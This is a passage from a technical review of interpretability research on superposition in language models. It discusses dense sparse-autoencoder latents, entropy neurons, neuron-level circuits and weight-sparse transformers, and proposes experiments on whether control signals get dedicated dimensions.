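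This account can explain why coordinate 275 became dominant rather than another coordinate, but it doesn't explain why any single coordinate did. The starting values came from a Gaussian distribution, which is the same in every direction. A value of −3.7 accounts for only about 2 percent of the squared length of a typical starting vector with 768 coordinates. Without an axis-dependent step in training, the feedback should have strengthened a general direction related to "the", spread over many coordinates. The post's small demonstration doesn't resolve this, because one coordinate deliberately starts with a much larger value. An optimizer that scales each coordinate separately could be the axis-dependent step, though the post doesn't test this.

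The alignment was also only partial. The best match to the overall token frequencies put about half its weight on coordinate 275 and a quarter each on coordinates 360 and 573. Of these last two, one favoured tokens suited to the start of a document and the other favoured tokens suited to the middle of a word. The evidence comes from one short training run, with no other random seeds, no rotated version of the model and no measurements of how much other features overlap with the coordinate. It shows that a confidence signal can concentrate on a few coordinates early in training, but not that any of them is a dedicated dimension.

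## Whether trained models show the predicted split

Confidence neurons are only a few of a language model's signals, and researchers found them by searching among neurons, so a test of the theory has to compare many signals of different kinds. The capacity argument predicts that important signals, and signals that vary on a large share of inputs, overlap less with other features than rare semantic features do. Semantic features represent content, such as a topic or a word.

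Alignment should be tested separately by comparing how often control signals and semantic features of the same density and importance line up with neurons. Control signals should line up more often if adjusting the network's computation is in itself a reason for a signal to get a neuron, and equally often if only density and importance matter.

Both tests require a list of the model's features and their directions. In a trained model, researchers have to estimate these, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

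### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. From a vector x it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has many more entries, called latents, than x. The activation function σ keeps the latents from being negative. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. Training brings x̂ close to x while holding most latents at zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the k largest. If the model's vectors are sums of a few feature directions, the latents should correspond to features.

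Not all latents are sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, trained on GPT-2 Small, had many that were active extremely often. This autoencoder kept 512 latents active on every token, so the average density had to be 512/2,048, or 25 percent. The method alone can therefore produce dense latents. But dense latents also appear in autoencoders with a much lower average density, and it was unclear whether those came from the model or the method.

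### Where dense latents come from

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied this question using the language model Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

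If the training method were responsible, the new autoencoder should have developed dense latents again, but it developed far fewer than either the original or the control. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

The density therefore comes from something in the residual stream, though not necessarily from a dense feature. Suppose 100 independent features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, and all overlap slightly with the same direction. About 63 percent of tokens would activate at least one of them, so a latent along that direction could be dense. Removing the direction would also remove the latent, as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, and they consider it an open problem to distinguish them from true dense features.

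Many dense latents also form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent by comparing it with every other one, multiplying the cosine between the two latents' encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder weights, and taking the highest product. Exact opposites score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30 percent of tokens. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Small and with a different type of autoencoder.

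In the toy model, an antipodal pair is two features that share a dimension, but in an autoencoder it can also be a single feature. Latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two of them to represent a feature that takes both signs, one for positive values and one for negative values. Such a feature would look the same as two features sharing a dimension, even if it had a dimension to itself.

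### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, whole text throughout |
| Context-binding | The topic or entity currently under discussion | Mainly middle layers |
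| Null space | Directions with little direct effect on the logits | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Dense only in the final layer |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variation in the activations | Many layers |

Some of these latents are control signals. In the null-space class, removing the directions of one pair of latents lowered the entropy of the model's output, and the effect shrank when the researchers held the normalization divisor fixed. Entropy neurons use the same mechanism, which the researchers found here by searching over directions. Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy.

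The alphabet and meaningful-word latents carry content, so density doesn't separate control signals from semantic ones. Density can also vary within a class. A latent that promotes tokens starting with "c" was active on 14 percent of tokens, while one for tokens starting with "cu" was active on 0.6 percent.

The context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of one feature per dimension. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of a pair or the other and asked a second language model which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the most effective pairs, the second model rated the answer unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when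 they came from other texts. A pair's direction may work as a register that holds a different topic in each text, or it may represent one abstract property that is hard to put into words.

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents.

### Dedicated dimensions or a shared subspace

Giving each dense latent its own dimension would use less than 5 percent of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. At layer 25, 21 dense alphabet latents made up 20 percent of all dense latents, which implies a total of about 105. If most of the latents form opposed pairs, each pair could share one dimension, and they would need about half as many.

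The null-space latents show that dense latents are concentrated in the ten directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks most, but they aren't evidence that sparse features avoid those directions. Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder weight lies in these ten directions. The share was below 0.2 for 99.6 percent of latents, and three quarters of the exceptions were dense. But a random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have only about 0.07 of its length in a given set of ten, so low shares are expected by chance.

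It also suggests that they share it. The exceptions make up 40 percent of the dense latents, or about 42 latents in 21 opposed pairs. That many pairs cannot all be perpendicular to one another within ten dimensions, although they may differ outside that space.

Autoencoders are also unreliable at recovering individual directions inside a dense subspace. Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the features are rare, latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are a bad choice because representing either feature takes two latents instead of one. If both features are active on nearly every token, two latents are needed anyway, and the rotated pair reconstructs the vectors just as well. Sun and colleagues point out that dense latents may span the same space as the true dense features without aligning with them.

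The subspace itself looks more reliable. For latents active on more than 20 percent of tokens, it stayed similar from layer 10 to layer 22, though it was different in the first five layers and changed again in the last few. This is consistent with the model keeping a group of dense signals in the same subspace across those middle layers. Testing the capacity argument requires knowing whether rare features overlap with that subspace less than chance would predict, which neither the ablation nor the opposed pairs can show.

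### Rare features spread over many neurons

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the evidence on semantic features. It used a much larger dictionary, an autoencoder with about one million latents trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. For each latent in a random sample, the researchers searched all earlier layers for the neuron whose activity correlated most closely with it. For 82 percent of these latents, the best correlation was 0.3 or less, so the neuron could linearly account for at most 9 percent of the latent's variance. The latents didn't correlate strongly with single coordinates of the residual stream either.

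Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average density was below 0.03 percent. The theory predicts that features this rare will share neurons. The result agrees with that prediction, but it includes no comparison with dense or especially important features.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an example of features sharing neurons in the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to compound words, using sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that read only a set number of neurons. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" and mostly not to either word alone. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly. But few other phrases activated all three, and the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost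 perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

Compound words suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. Two such features are never active together, so they avoid the kind of interference that the two-feature calculation penalizes.

However, a feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with three dedicated neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer.

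### Semantic features with their own neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected a different result for context features, which describe a whole passage, such as whether it is in French. They reasoned that these features are important enough to justify a full neuron and hard to store in superposition. Using probes, they found neurons that were active almost exclusively in French text, in code written in the language Go, or in US patent documents. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code.

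Setting such a neuron to zero raised the loss in its own context and left other contexts nearly unchanged. Removing the French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model increased the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent, but removing one neuron from the 6.9-billion-parameter model increased it by only 0.2 percent.

Context features fit the interference argument better than their overall density suggests. If 1 percent of a model's training text is French, a feature for French has a density of only 0.01, but it is active whenever any feature specific to French text is active. Under the two-feature condition, the French feature would therefore have to be only slightly more important than one of those features to keep its own dimension.

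These neurons are also the clearest counterexample to the idea that semantic features are distributed and control signals are not. The features they represent are semantic, yet those features align with individual neurons about as closely as any that researchers have found in language models.

It is still hard to prove that a neuron has only one feature. The French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons do not respond to comments. Rare features are easy to miss. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 on a test set, but titles made up less than half of its activations in ordinary text. Most of its other activations were on section headings, and the test set contained very few of those.

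### Small circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform some task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They estimated how much each unit contributed, kept the units with the highest scores, and set all others to their average.

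About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller, and circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP's output were about 100 times larger than those made of neurons. The researchers attribute this last difference to the activation function, an explanation that agrees with the alignment argument. The task is a grammatical one with no obvious control function.

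A second experiment used 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that example, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

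These results don't contradict the poor matches between latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. A neuron that carries 20 rare features will act like a dedicated neuron in any task that involves only one of them. A small circuit therefore shows that few neurons matter for a task, not that each of them has a single feature. For example, one neuron in the Dallas circuit helps produce "Austin", but its description is about words ending in "un".

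### The selection problem

The search method affects how closely units appear to align with neurons. Searches over neurons can only find signals that at least roughly line up with neurons. Dictionary methods find directions, most of which won't match any neuron.

Suppose a model has 1,000 control signals and 100,000 semantic features, and 1 percent of each group has a dedicated neuron. A search for neurons with unusual effects on confidence might find the ten control signals that have dedicated neurons. A random sample of 100 semantic latents from a dictionary would include about one that has a dedicated neuron. Comparing the two samples would suggest that control signals always have dedicated neurons and semantic features almost never do, although the true rate is 1 percent for both.

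Much of the apparent contrast in trained models could have arisen this way. Researchers have found both kinds of signal with both kinds of search:

| | Control signals | Semantic features |
|---|---|---|
| Search over neurons | Entropy neurons | Neurons for French and for Go code |
| Search over directions | Dense latents that regulate entropy | Most latents in Claude 3 Sonnet |

Every cell in the table has examples, so neither kind of signal is always aligned or always distributed. The table can't show how often each combination occurs, because no column contains a representative sample.

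### Why a dictionary gives unreliable capacities

Applying the capacity formula to the directions in an autoencoder doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the dictionary limits their average capacity. Capacities within a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so doubling the number of latents halves the limit on the average, even though the model hasn't changed. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, the average is at most 0.14 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and at most 0.07 for one of 32,768.

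Individual capacities are no safer:

| What the dictionary does | Effect on a feature with a true capacity of 1 |
|---|---|
| Uses two opposite latents for one signed feature | Each latent has capacity 1/2 |
| Splits the feature into two latents with a cosine of 0.9 | Each latent has capacity 0.55 |
| Includes an unused latent in the same direction | Capacity falls to 1/2 |

Dense latents would be especially prone to the first error because many of them form opposed pairs. Unused latents are also common. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary by Templeton and colleagues were inactive across ten million tokens. However, capacity looks too high when the dictionary misses features that overlap with a latent.

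Good scores on standard evaluations don't rule out these problems. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoid using the weights for this reason. Their measure adds up each latent's activations over many inputs and divides by the total for all latents, which gives a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

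F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

With 100 equal shares, F is 100. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives an estimate of the layer's superposition. In toy models, this estimate agreed well with the known value. In Pythia 70M, it was highest in the early MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues had also concluded from large input weights and negative biases that the early layers of Pythia models use the most superposition.

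This measure can't show whether a particular signal has its own dimension. If one of the 100 latents becomes ten times as active as the others, F falls to about 88, whether or not its direction overlaps with theirs.

### What a decisive comparison would need

In a better test, researchers would list control and semantic signals without regard to neurons or dictionary latents, then match them in pairs. The final layer of Gemma 2 2B is a possible starting point because it has both alphabet latents, which carry content, and null-space latents, which regulate entropy, and some of both are dense.

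Matching for importance is harder than matching for density. Ablation measures a signal's total value, not its importance in the toy model's sense. Researchers could estimate importance by adding small random errors to a signal and measuring the increase in loss, but if the signal's direction overlaps with those of other features, the errors will disturb those features too.

The natural baseline for overlap is chance. On average, a 100-dimensional subspace contains 4.3 percent of the squared length of a random direction in 2,304 dimensions. If the directions of rare features had only 1 percent of their squared length in a dense subspace of that size, they would overlap with it less than random directions do. This measurement doesn't depend on how an autoencoder rotates the latents inside the subspace, but it does require good estimates of the rare features' directions.

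Such measurements on a finished model could reveal a difference between matched signals but not its cause. That would take training runs that change one suspected cause at a time. The experiments on small networks and outlier coordinates suggest what to expect:

| Change to training | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| An MLP activation function that treats all directions alike | Features stop lining up with neurons but can keep dedicated dimensions |
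| A rotated optimizer and a single normalization gain | Signals stop lining up with residual stream coordinates but still line up with MLP neurons |
| A constant normalization divisor | No dimension is set aside for regulating confidence through vector length |
| Wider layers and the same data | More features get a whole dimension |

Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, and the models would have to reach a similar loss, since a model that has learned less may have fewer features to store.

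Training experiments with sparse weights come close to one part of this design. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Weight sparsity makes the coordinate axes special even in the residual stream, because reading a feature that lies along one coordinate takes one weight, while reading one spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates takes 1,000.

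At the same loss, the circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, used one neuron to detect quotation marks and another to distinguish single from double ones. Some, but not all, of the units in these circuits responded to only one thing across the whole training text. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

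Semantic features can therefore get dedicated neurons when training discourages spreading them out, even if they have no control function. But the sparse models also had a limit on how many activations could be nonzero, and Gao and colleagues didn't match features by density or importance. At a fixed model size, sparser weights made the models worse at predicting code.
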